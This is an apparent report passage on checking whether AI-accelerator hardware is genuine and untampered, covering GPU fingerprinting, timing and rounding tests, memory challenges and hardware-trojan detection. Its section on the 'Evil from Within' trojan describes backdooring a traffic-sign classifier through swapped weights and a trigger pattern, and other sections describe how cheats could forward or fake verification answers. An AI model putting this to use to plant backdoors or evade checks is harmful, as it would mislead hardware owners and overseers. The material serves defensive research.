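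Makers would therefore have to certify the new keys while the old algorithm was still safe, or recall and inspect the GPUs. An operator with a well-guarded data centre could enrol its machines in one planned update. GPUs in storage or on the second-hand market might miss it, leaving later buyers without reliable cryptographic proof that the chips were genuine.

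## Experiments in recognising a GPU by its behaviour

In April 2024, users tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs to io.net, a network where people rent out their GPUs over the internet for crypto tokens. They were inventing GPUs to collect rewards, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The network had recently reported more than half a million machines. io.net's first tests cut the number to 120,000, but cheaters had got past those tests too, and the company eventually counted about 12,000 real GPUs, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. The attack figures come from io.net's chief executive, who was answering critics of the company's numbers and had a reason to blame attackers.

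A GPU's reported model name is easy to fake, as the graphics cards with rewritten firmware showed, but its work is much harder to fake. IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News* describes how io.net sent heavy jobs to machines it suspected and banned those that could not finish them. Attestation would be better evidence, but many consumer cards have no attestation keys.

### Fingerprints of models and of single chips

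A fingerprint is a pattern in a chip's timing, arithmetic or power use that helps to identify it. According to *CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising processors, a fingerprint needs to be unique, meaning that two devices rarely share one, and stable, meaning that a device keeps the same one over time, even if somebody tries to change it. A fingerprint shared by every H100 is enough to expose a cheaper card sold as an H100, but an owner needs a fingerprint of the individual chip to notice that a repair shop has returned a different H100.

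Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly precise. A physically unclonable function (PUF) uses these differences to identify a chip. The verifier sends a challenge *c*, and the chip returns a response *R*(*c*) that depends on its physical details. In principle nobody, including the maker, can build a second chip with the same responses, and the chip need not store a key that a thief could extract. Some chips contain special PUF circuits, but researchers working on GPUs have mostly looked for a similar effect in ordinary hardware, using only software.

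Much of the early work was about privacy. DrawnApart, published in 2022, showed that a web page could use small speed differences among a GPU's processing units to help recognise a visitor's device. In 2025, Hohentanner and colleagues ran parts of a GPU in parallel and used the order in which they finished as a fingerprint. Both techniques could help websites track people, and later work on identifying data-centre GPUs built on them.

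### Timing maps

The L40, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA, has 142 small processors that share a pool of fast memory called the L2 cache. A processor that is close to the data it wants gets it sooner. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, had each processor read from the cache while the others waited, and counted the clock cycles. The reads took between 222 and 339 cycles. The researchers approximated the time for processor *s* to reach part *r* of the cache as

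*L*(*s*, *r*) = *μ* + *a*(*s*) + *b*(*r*),

where *μ* is the average time, *a*(*s*) is the effect of the processor's position and *b*(*r*) is the effect of the data's position. This simple sum explained 87% of the variation.

They then mapped a second L40. The two cards' averages were almost the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but their maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told the cards apart every time. GPUs of the same model can therefore differ measurably. But comparing two cards cannot show how often cards of the same model would match, and these two ran different drivers, which might account for some of the difference.

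Another likely cause of the pattern is which two of the 144 processors in the L40's full design NVIDIA disables on each card. There are 10,296 possible pairs, so if the choice of pair explained most of the pattern, some cards in a large fleet would have nearly identical maps.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested stability for longer. They kept an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and mapped it about once a minute. The correlation between the first map and each later one stayed above 0.9997. To test uniqueness, they compared that card with only one other, an RTX PRO 6000, which is a different model with more processors and three times the memory. Their classifier separated the two perfectly, but a check of memory size would have done the same. The study is good evidence that a map is stable for hours, but it did not test whether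 two cards of the same model can be told apart.

The same researchers found that maps reveal the general layout of a GPU:

- The older V100 showed no internal division.
- The H200 had two groups of 66 processors, and reaching memory on the other side took 31 extra cycles.
- The B200, which joins two dies in one package, had two groups of 74 and a penalty of 30 cycles.

A V100 falsely labelled as an H200 would therefore fail the test. An H100 module might pass because it has the same processor design as the H200, although it has much less memory.

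### A register of fingerprints

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) proposes that makers record each GPU's fingerprints before selling it. The aim is to check that exported chips stay where their owners say they are, without relying on keys that someone with laboratory equipment might extract. Buyers could use the same records to check a chip's origin.

The test makes the GPU's processors race to increase a shared counter, over and over. Each processor records the number it gets, so the results show the order in which the processors arrived. A random number, the seed, determines which part of each processor takes part and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. To compare two fingerprints *x* and *y*, the researchers added up the differences between their entries:

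*D*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|.

The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. Eight of every ten runs served as the register and the other two as later checks. The closest match in the register was the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, they identified the right GPU every time.

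This is the best evidence so far that software can recognise individual data-centre GPUs, because all 24 were the same model. However, every GPU the researchers checked was already in the register, so the program only had to pick the closest of 24. A buyer who suspects a substitute needs a test that can reject a card that is not in the register, and they did not measure how well theirs does this. The sample was also small. Its 24 GPUs form 276 pairs that the program could confuse, while 100,000 GPUs would form about 5 billion.

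Registering a GPU at the factory would take nearly six and a half hours for 1,000 seeds with eight runs each, because each run lasts about 2.9 seconds.

### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they calculate, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with rounding to whole numbers. Adding 0.4 to 100.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding that to 100.4 gives 101. GPU models group their additions differently, so the same AI model produces slightly different numbers on each.

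*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) set out the basic task of working out which hardware and software produced an output when the neural network and input are known. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to language models by training a classifier on the scores that a model gives to possible next words. The classifier picked the right one of 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In a set-up closer to a commercial service, with only two GPU models to distinguish (the L40 and the A40), accuracy was 98.5%.

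*FloatDoor* (2026) compared rounding on 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and several makers' CPUs. Only two pairs of platforms consistently matched, both made up of similar server CPUs.

Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the Quadro RTX 8000 from the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation. The Quadro is a professional card with 48 gigabytes of memory and the GeForce is a gaming card with 11, so a fraudster could pass off the GeForce as the Quadro. A memory test would expose the substitution. The method also worked much less well when the researchers did not know which AI model was running, so it is less useful to customers of a service that keeps its model secret.

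Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that different cards of the same model give bit-identical results when they run the same software and workload. Rounding therefore cannot identify an individual chip. Results also matched between A100s on plug-in cards and A100s on server modules, so a rounding test would probably not have settled the question of the two doubtful H100s. The test can still help a buyer who receives a hundred supposedly identical cards, because a card that gives different results with the same software and workload is either a different model or faulty.

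Cankaya's findings contradict Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), who argue in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* that results vary even in a controlled environment, which would rule out exact comparison. Cankaya traced most of the variation to differences in software and in the number of requests the GPU handles together. The only true randomness he found came from a few functions in which parts of the GPU add to the same total in an unpredictable order. His evidence is more convincing because he reproduced the results, although he tested only NVIDIA GPUs and did not test training.

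Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of the A100, H100, L40 and L40S on an ordinary CPU. In one test, it matched every one of about 71 million intermediate values. A buyer could use such a program to calculate the right answer without owning a genuine GPU. A cheat could do the same, though far more slowly than a real GPU, so a rounding test needs a time limit.

### Speed and memory tests

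*SAGE* (2022) describes a timed test for an untrusted GPU. A program on the host processor repeatedly sends the GPU a challenge, and the GPU must return the correct checksum within the expected time. Tampering with the GPU's program should add work and delay the answer. SAGE runs the timing program in the kind of protected CPU environment that the TEE.fail attack later undermined.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for memory. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then sent unpredictable numbers that the GPU had to combine with that data. In 550 tests, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory than when it was in the GPU's own memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so a card with only 24 gigabytes would have to keep most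 of it elsewhere, and its answers would be late.

They also tested speed with puzzles, including one in which the GPU multiplies two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 32,768 rows and columns. This takes about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check the answer *C* without repeating the work by choosing a random list of numbers *v* and testing whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*,

with some allowance for rounding. A wrong answer passes one such check with a probability of at most one half, so it passes five with a probability of at most 1 in 32. The five checks need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. An H100 module's advertised speed at this kind of work is about six times that of an RTX 4090, so a disguised 4090 would be obvious.

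Monfared and colleagues designed the tests to detect undeclared use of a GPU, and the answers slowed when the GPU was also running other AI programs. The researchers did not set pass marks or report how often the tests would wrongly accept or reject a GPU. A genuine card that is busy or badly cooled could fail, so a buyer should test it with nothing else running. None of the tests would distinguish a worn H100 that still runs at full speed from a new one.

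### Watching a GPU while it works

A GPU that passes inspection on delivery can still run a tampered program. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for signs of tampering in side channels, which are measurable effects of a computation such as its timing or memory use. The system reads the GPU's own counts of events, such as instructions executed and data read from memory. It compares these counts with recordings of normal runs of the same program and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

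The researchers attacked programs on a V100 and an RTX 4060:

| Attack | Average share of attacks detected | Average share of normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking a program through a memory error | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Repeated memory access meant to flip stored bits | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | 100% | 4% |

For one short sorting program, the system flagged 25% of normal runs, because the counters update too slowly to capture much of a brief task. Even a 2% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a data centre that runs thousands of programs an hour. Other programs on the same GPU also distorted the recordings.

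ShadowScope assumes that the counters are accurate. Malicious firmware could falsify them, so the method is better suited to catching an outside attacker than a dishonest supplier. Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version that checks the counters inside the GPU and slows programs by 4.6% on average, but a manufacturer would have to build it into new chips.

### Ageing, temperature and new drivers

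An owner may want to recognise a GPU after several years, but neither timing-map experiment lasted more than six hours. Nobody knows how much years of heat would change a map or a race result. Alpay and Başaran found that an L40's average map barely changed during an hour at full load, but the finer details changed more. A program trained on an idle L40 to recognise which of its processors was running identified the right one only 8.5% of the time under load. After retraining under load, it was right 91.4% of the time.

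Tee and Happel list temperature, transport and power cycling among the conditions they still need to test. They suggest recording fingerprints under a range of conditions, or modelling how the fingerprints change and correcting for it. Temperature should not affect rounding in a healthy GPU, but it can affect speed, because GPUs slow down when they overheat.

Software updates are a bigger problem for rounding tests. Cankaya found differences of 1–5% in a model's intermediate values between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, but none between 12.8 and 12.9 on the A100. A buyer can avoid the problem by always running the test from a fixed disk image. The same precaution makes sense for timing tests, since nobody has published timing maps of one card under several drivers.

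### Recorded and forwarded answers

Tee and Happel's seeds work like the nonce in attestation. Each check uses a new, unpredictable seed, so answers recorded from earlier checks are useless. But a factory register can hold only a limited number of seeds, and someone who stole the register could answer without the GPU. A cheat might also learn to predict the answers. Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed in 2010 that machine learning models trained on enough recorded responses could do this for several types of PUF. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests and keeping some unseen, so that a cheat who had defeated every known test could still face a new one.

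As with attestation, a cheat can forward a fresh challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere. Monfared and colleagues make it hard to use a different GPU model for this, but they explicitly accept answers from another GPU of the same model. A chip fingerprint would rule out that other GPU, but would not show that the right GPU is where the seller says it is.

Tee and Happel propose a time limit, because a signal takes longer to travel to a distant GPU and back, but the margin is tight. If someone cheating made the 2.9-second test run 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough for a round trip through optical fibre to a GPU about 2,900 kilometres away.

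Alpay and Alpay combine a timing map with a separate measurement of network delays. In one test, the method placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. They argue that the map prevents forwarding because another GPU could not reproduce it. However, a provider could put a small computer at the claimed site to answer the network measurement and send the mapping program to the real GPU elsewhere. The provider could also invent the timings. A verifier can confirm that nobody has altered the results file since it was created, but not that a GPU produced the timings.

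As with attestation, a buyer who has the card can prevent forwarding by disconnecting the test machine from the network. A rental network could make cheating more expensive by running the memory test simultaneously on every GPU a member claims to have. One H100 posing as ten would then need to hold 600 gigabytes of random data.

### What a buyer can do without the maker

A buyer with a suitable computer and some programming skill can already run most of these tests, but it is often hard to find something to compare the results with.

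| Question | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the card have the advertised memory? | Fill the memory with random data and read it back | The maker's specification |
| Is it fast enough to be this model? | Time a large matrix multiplication | Results from a genuine card with similar cooling |
| Does its arithmetic match this model? | Run a fixed AI model and compare every bit | A genuine card or a CPU emulator |
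| Is it the card that went out for repair? | Run the race test or make a timing map | The owner's own earlier record |
| Is it the chip that left the factory? | Run the race test with a registered seed | A fingerprint recorded by the maker |

The first three tests would catch a cheaper card sold as an expensive one, including most of the graphics-card frauds reported so far. A person buying one second-hand card has to rely on published results or borrow a genuine card. The owner can prepare for the repair check just by recording a few fingerprints while the card is still in the server, but the check remains experimental.

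The factory check requires the maker to measure every chip, protect the register for years and answer buyers' queries. No maker is known to offer this. If the register also held the date of first sale, buyers could use it to detect a used chip sold as new, which they cannot do with attestation alone. A maker could offer the same service more cheaply by linking sale dates to the identity keys that recent data-centre GPUs already contain. Fingerprints would be most useful for cards without such a key, or if thieves learned to copy the keys.

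## Experiments in finding altered circuits inside a chip

Neither fingerprints nor attestation can reveal that somebody altered a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. To find such a change, an examiner has to trigger it, measure its side effects or inspect the silicon.

### Triggers and payloads

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which then does the damage. The payload might shut the chip down, leak an encryption key or switch off the protection on part of the memory.

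In a functional test, engineers feed a chip inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. Suppose a trigger responds only when one particular 64-bit number, out of about 18 billion billion, passes through a circuit. Testing a billion random numbers a second for a minute would have about one chance in 300 million of finding it. Engineers design factory tests to find broken wires and transistors, so an extra circuit that leaves the others working will not make a chip fail.

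An attacker can make the trigger even rarer by requiring several events in a fixed order. Some trojans have no trigger at all, such as the altered arithmetic units that wear out early. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described trojans that change only a transistor's doping (the impurities that control how it conducts), so the circuit keeps its normal shape.

### A trojan in a machine-learning accelerator

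Accelerator designers seldom know which AI models customers will run, so Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built a trojan that an attacker can program after the accelerator is in use (*Evil from Within*, 2023). They put it into the DPU, a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, and made a traffic-sign classifier mistake stop signs for right-of-way signs.

The DPU cannot hold a whole model, so it loads the weights in small batches. The trojan sits in the loading circuit and contains a short list of memory addresses and replacement weights. When the DPU loads data from a listed address, the trojan substitutes the replacement weights before any arithmetic begins. The model file does not change, so its hash still matches, and inspecting the software would not reveal the trojan.

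The attacker wants to replace as few weights as possible, because each one takes up memory in the trojan. Let *θ* be the model's original weights, *δ* the changes to them, *x* a picture of a stop sign and *T* a small pattern added to the picture. If *f* is the classifier, the problem is to find the *δ* with the fewest non-zero entries for which

*f*(*θ* + *δ*, *x*) = "stop" and *f*(*θ* + *δ*, *x* + *T*) = "right of way".

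The researchers used 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city in place of the original training data. Their sparsest solution changed two weights, but by so much that converting the model to the DPU's 8-bit numbers altered more than 43,000 weights. A method that also penalised large changes needed to change seven weights but left the others unchanged.

The conversion also weakened the backdoor, so they settled on 30 replacement weights for the test on the DPU. When a pattern covered 6.25% of the picture, the classifier misread stop signs 78% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 94%, the same as the untampered 8-bit model's. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down. The paper reports that 0.069% of the weights were altered, but this figure seems to count only the network's last layer. The whole network has more than 14 million weights,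 so the share altered across the network is far smaller.

#### The access it requires

The attack requires access twice. Someone has to alter the design before or during manufacture, and someone later has to reach a working device, extract the model, calculate the replacement weights and load them. With a car, the later step could happen during a routine inspection. Different people could carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's work.

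Warnecke and colleagues tested the trojan on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, and loaded the replacement weights by reconfiguring it. An ordinary accelerator has fixed circuits, so its trojan would need a hidden channel for loading the weights, and they did not build one. They argue that the attack would also work on Google's TPU because its architecture is similar. This is plausible for the substitution circuit, but nobody has demonstrated it on a manufactured chip.

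A data centre would also be a harder target than a car. Its operators change models often, and the same weights may not return to the same memory addresses. The backdoor did survive 20 rounds of further training, and the researchers suggest that a trojan could recognise weights by their leading digits. But anyone who can extract the model from a data centre could simply steal it, so the trojan would appeal mainly to a saboteur.

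Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing the accelerator's results with those of the same 8-bit model running in software. This should work well against their own trojan, because it swaps the weights for every picture, not only those with the pattern. The classifier's scores should therefore differ slightly almost every time, and a program that reproduces the accelerator's rounding exactly, like Cankaya's for NVIDIA GPUs, could detect the difference. The comparison would miss a more elaborate trojan that swaps the weights only when the pattern appears, unless the tester happened to use the pattern.

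### Comparing a chip with its design file

Engineers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that they place in rows. One type, for example, outputs a 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Filler cells occupy the gaps and do no computing, so they are a convenient place for an attacker to add circuitry. The design file records the type and position of every cell, so an examiner with a good enough microscope can check the finished chip against it.

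In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether altered circuits could be found in chips from four manufacturing generations. Generations are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a denser chip. A "red team" made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file. It replaced six working cells with other types and four more with filler cells, which made the real chip appear to contain four added logic cells. A "blue team" then had to find every place where the chip and file differed, which is the same task as if the chips themselves had been altered.

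The blue team milled open each package, etched away the silicon from the back and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the photographs together, cropped out the image of each cell and compared it with a reference image of the type it was supposed to be.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells checked | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
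| Area photographed | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Software time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, some of them caused by dust. In *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, Puschner calls this "a very good rate". An analyst could check the 517 pictures by eye in about a day. All three misses were on the densest chip, possibly because its pictures were too poor or its cells look too much alike.

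#### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same pictures to find out which explanation was right. They reduced each cell type to the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots, and combined 50 examples of each type to remove noise. They scored pairs of types by the share of vias that matched, so a pair with 12 matches among 16 vias scored 0.75.

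The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older chips and 0.5 for the 28 nm chip. Five pairs of cell types on the 28 nm chip scored a perfect 1 even though the cells in each pair do different things. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97.

Most of the lookalike cells have opposite functions. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they match. On the 90 nm chip, the two cells have their vias in almost the same places. An attacker who swaps one for the other inverts the circuit's output without moving any wires.

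To show what this could do, the researchers altered layouts of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the processor give every program full privileges, so any program could read protected keys or bypass secure boot. They checked the layouts in simulation but did not manufacture them. This trojan has no trigger, so an ordinary test that tried to read protected memory would expose it. A version that stayed hidden until triggered would need many more swaps.

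The same work's new scoring method found every change in the original experiment, including the three that the blue team had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on all but the 65 nm chip. Those three misses were therefore software failures. However, the red team had chosen its replacements at random, while a knowledgeable attacker would choose lookalikes, which this method cannot detect. Microscopy that also shows the doping might distinguish some of them, but imaging a whole chip that way would be expensive.

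A chip designer can apply the remedy with little effect on the chip. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. The chip grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would not look like any cell the designer had used. The buyer of a finished accelerator cannot apply this remedy and would not normally know whether the designer had.

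### Infrared and X-ray inspection

Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a suitable camera can photograph a chip's circuits through the back without damaging them. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a way to do this with chips still in their packages. The method would suit many accelerators fairly well, because removing the cooler exposes the back of the die.

But the infrared pictures are too coarse to show what a cell does. A microscope cannot separate details much closer together than *λ*/(2*NA*), where *λ* is the wavelength of the light and *NA* is the lens's numerical aperture, which is at most 1 in air. For infrared light of about 1,000 nanometres, the limit is roughly 500 nanometres. An average cell on the 28 nm chip, including all its transistors, was only about 800 nanometres across, and cells on a current accelerator are much smaller.

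Infrared imaging is therefore better at catching counterfeits. It can show whether the large blocks of a chip, such as its processors and memory, are where they should be. The buyer needs only a picture of a genuine chip for comparison, not the maker's files, and a cheaper die with a re-engraved code would probably not match it.

X-rays can reveal much finer detail, but Dorschel and colleagues note that work at the necessary resolution has so far relied on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. A 2019 comparison of methods put the volume of chip that such imaging could cover at a few dozen cubic micrometres, a tiny fraction of an AI accelerator die. Ordinary laboratory X-ray machines can examine a whole package, but only for coarse faults such as a missing die, the wrong number of memory stacks or an extra chip on the board.

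### Screening by power use

A chip's power use varies with the work it does, so an extra circuit or a changed program may alter it detectably. Laboratories have long measured power use to investigate suspect parts. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so as a routine check on incoming goods, between a quick functional test and slow laboratory work.

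Researchers recorded the power use of a small Atmel microcontroller while it encrypted data. A neural network trained on 1,600 recordings of normal operation then scored how unusual each new recording was. They used another 400 normal recordings to set the threshold for flagging. The network flagged 93% of recordings from the tampered version at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 97% at a 5% rate.

That version combined four kinds of tampering, which the researchers also tested one at a time:

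| Change | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work when the input starts with a certain byte | 100% | 100% |
| A delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in each result | 53% | 70% |
| A hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% | 0% |

The test missed the hidden command because it never used it, and a dormant hardware trojan would be hard to detect for the same reason. The other results are weaker than they look because all four changes were in firmware, not circuits, and every recording came from one chip in one session. The experiment therefore did not test whether the method can tell tampering from normal differences between chips, which a buyer screening a shipment would have to do.

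The detector flagged none of the hidden-command recordings at either the 1% or the 5% setting. Random guessing should have flagged about 1% and 5% of them, respectively, so the result suggests that something besides the tampering distinguished the sets of recordings.

Recording takes minutes and training takes tens of minutes, while X-ray or destructive analysis takes hours or days. The method does not destroy the chip. The buyer needs chips known to be good, but not the design files, and has to train a new model for each type of chip and each test program.

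Trojans would be much harder to find in an accelerator than in a microcontroller. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that measurements of this kind can typically detect trojans no smaller than between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the whole design. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that would be between 8 million and 80 million transistors, far more than a useful trojan needs.

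### Test programs for bought-in processors

Most ways of finding a trojan require a chip known to be clean or the maker's design files, and the buyer of an ordinary processor has neither. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test such processors using only public information. They assume that an attacker will choose a trigger that seldom occurs in normal use, so they try to cause as many rare events as possible during testing.

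The researchers started from an open-source processor whose internal signals they could observe in simulation. For a signal that is 1 with probability *p*, they defined its rarity as the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Software traced each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it, and a language model then wrote a short program to trigger it. When a program failed, the model received the error messages and tried again.

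The researchers then ran the programs on simulations of two other open-source processors that they treated as unknown. On Marocchino, which uses the same instruction set, the programs set off 253 of the 304 events with a rarity of 5% or less. On PicoRV32, which has a similar instruction set, they set off 86 of 101 such events. The share of triggers combining several events that the programs set off on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the arithmetic unit. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, wrote the programs, and a current model would probably write better ones.

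After setting off a trigger, the tester still has to notice the payload. A payload that crashes the processor or gives a wrong answer would be obvious, but one that slowly leaks a key might not be. The researchers did not insert any trojans, so their figures measure how many possible triggers the programs reached, not how many trojans they would catch. On a real chip, a tester could not look inside to confirm that a rare event had happened.

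No set of test programs can reliably expose a trojan whose trigger is rare enough. If each of *n* tests has an independent chance *p* of setting off the trojan, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance rises quickly with *n* when *p* is 1 in 100, but when the trigger is a random 64-bit number, it stays close to zero for any number of tests a buyer could run.

Adapting COVERT to a GPU would be difficult because COVERT needs an open design with the same or a similar instruction set, and no open GPU closely resembles NVIDIA's GPUs. A GPU also has many parts that programs cannot reach directly.

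### From small chips to accelerators

None of these experiments used a leading AI accelerator, and each method loses something at that scale.

| Method | Time per chip | Destroys the chip? | What the examiner needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | One to three days for 1–2 mm² | Yes | The maker's design file | Four chips, 90 nm to 28 nm |
| Infrared camera | Probably minutes for a coarse picture | No | A picture of a genuine chip | Chips in their packages |
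| High-resolution X-ray | Hours to days, often for a fragment | Not in principle | A design file or genuine chip | Very small volumes |
| Power screening | Minutes, after training | No | Chips known to be good | One microcontroller |
| COVERT | The time to run a few hundred short programs | No | Public manuals and a similar open design | Two simulated processors |

Puschner and colleagues conclude that electron microscopy can scale to large chips if the images are good enough. Imaging less than a square millimetre of the 28 nm chip took 36 hours. An H100 die covers about 800 square millimetres, so one microscope would need almost three and a half years at that speed. The H100's cells are also much smaller and would need smaller pixels. Halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels, and usually the imaging time. A laboratory with many faster microscopes could cut this to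 months or less, but only a government or a chipmaker would be likely to afford it.

A billion cells would also produce roughly a quarter of a million false alarms at the 28 nm chip's rate of about 245 per million. Better software should reduce that number. But Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as they shrink, so the number of undetectable swaps may rise. They have only one 28 nm chip as evidence for this trend and no data from the generations that AI companies now buy.

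An accelerator's repetitive design could make altered circuits easier to find. An H100 contains more than a hundred copies of the same processor, so an examiner could compare the copies and look for differences, even without the design file. This would not reveal a trojan inserted into every copy.

Although inspection destroys the chip, it gives good evidence about the others if the foundry made them all from the same masks, because they then have the same circuits. The need for the design file is a bigger obstacle, because accelerator makers treat it as one of their most valuable secrets. A buyer without it could compare two chips, but would find no difference if both contained the trojan. Warnecke and colleagues point out that even a buyer who reconstructed the whole circuit from pictures would still have to recognise a malicious part in an unfamiliar design. For now, only the maker can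 realistically inspect a chip thoroughly, which doesn't help if the dishonest party works for the maker.

### How many people would have to cooperate

In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), from the US standards agency NIST and the University of Maryland, consider how dishonest people at different stages of the supply chain could work together. They divide a chip's life into eight stages, adapted from Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020), and find that an attacker can add a trojan to the chip itself in only three: design, integration (when engineers combine blocks from different suppliers) and manufacturing.

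The paper rates the threat from 0 to 10. The rating is 10 if the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer, and 6 without the designer. Designers are the most dangerous because they understand the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that nobody is likely to set off by accident. A manufacturer has to add something to a finished layout, where it is easier to find. The scale only ranks the combinations, so an attack rated 8 is not necessarily a third more likely than one rated 6.

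Rekhi and colleagues do not give a minimum number of conspirators, but Warnecke and colleagues write that a single dishonest party is often enough. Dorschel and colleagues describe an attack in which one person, at the foundry or on the route to it, swaps cells in the design file before mask production. The foundry's other staff would then produce the trojan without knowing it. Swapping cells in the file would need fewer accomplices than altering finished masks. It also weakens the argument that manufacturers are easier to catch, because replacing a cell with a lookalike adds nothing to the layout.

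Even a lone attacker has to get past other people's checks. Design firms can sign the file they send to the foundry and log every later change, which Dorschel and colleagues recommend as the basis for all other precautions. A dishonest designer also has to get the trojan past colleagues who review the code, and AI tools are making that review faster. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues used a language-model workflow to examine part of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator. In simulation, the part accepted all 31 test commands without checking whether the sender had permission. This was a possible weakness, not a trojan, and the rest of the chip may well perform the missing check. A reviewer could use a similar workflow to look for suspicious circuits.

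Layouts for newer chips are also vulnerable to an attacker at the foundry. In a contest based on a 7 nm process, four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to protect layouts against trojans. A team of three attackers found exploitable weaknesses even in highly optimised layouts.

Exploiting a trojan may take another accomplice. The trojan in *Evil from Within* is useless until somebody loads the replacement weights. Exploiting the altered Ibex processor only requires running a program on it, which any customer could do on a rented machine.

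### Too costly, or too hard to find?

According to Puschner and colleagues, the US Department of Defense first discussed hardware trojans publicly in 2005. Since then, nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious circuit hidden inside a commercial chip. In their discussion of attackers who infiltrate hardware, Rekhi and colleagues cite only one real-world report, a news story about Bloomberg's disputed account of chips added to Supermicro boards.

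One explanation, which is close to decisive for criminals, is that such attacks are not worth the trouble. An attacker has to place someone in a chip company or foundry, wait a year or more for the chips to reach customers, and hope that the right customer buys them. The attacker can't correct a mistake once the chips are made, and any chip that an investigator dissects becomes lasting evidence. Flaws in BMCs and UEFI are much easier to exploit, and they let an attacker choose the victim and delete the traces afterwards.

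It is weaker for states. Warnecke and colleagues consider their attack within reach of governments and multinational companies. A government may value access that survives every software update, and it might also want a trojan ready for a war and have no reason to use it before then.

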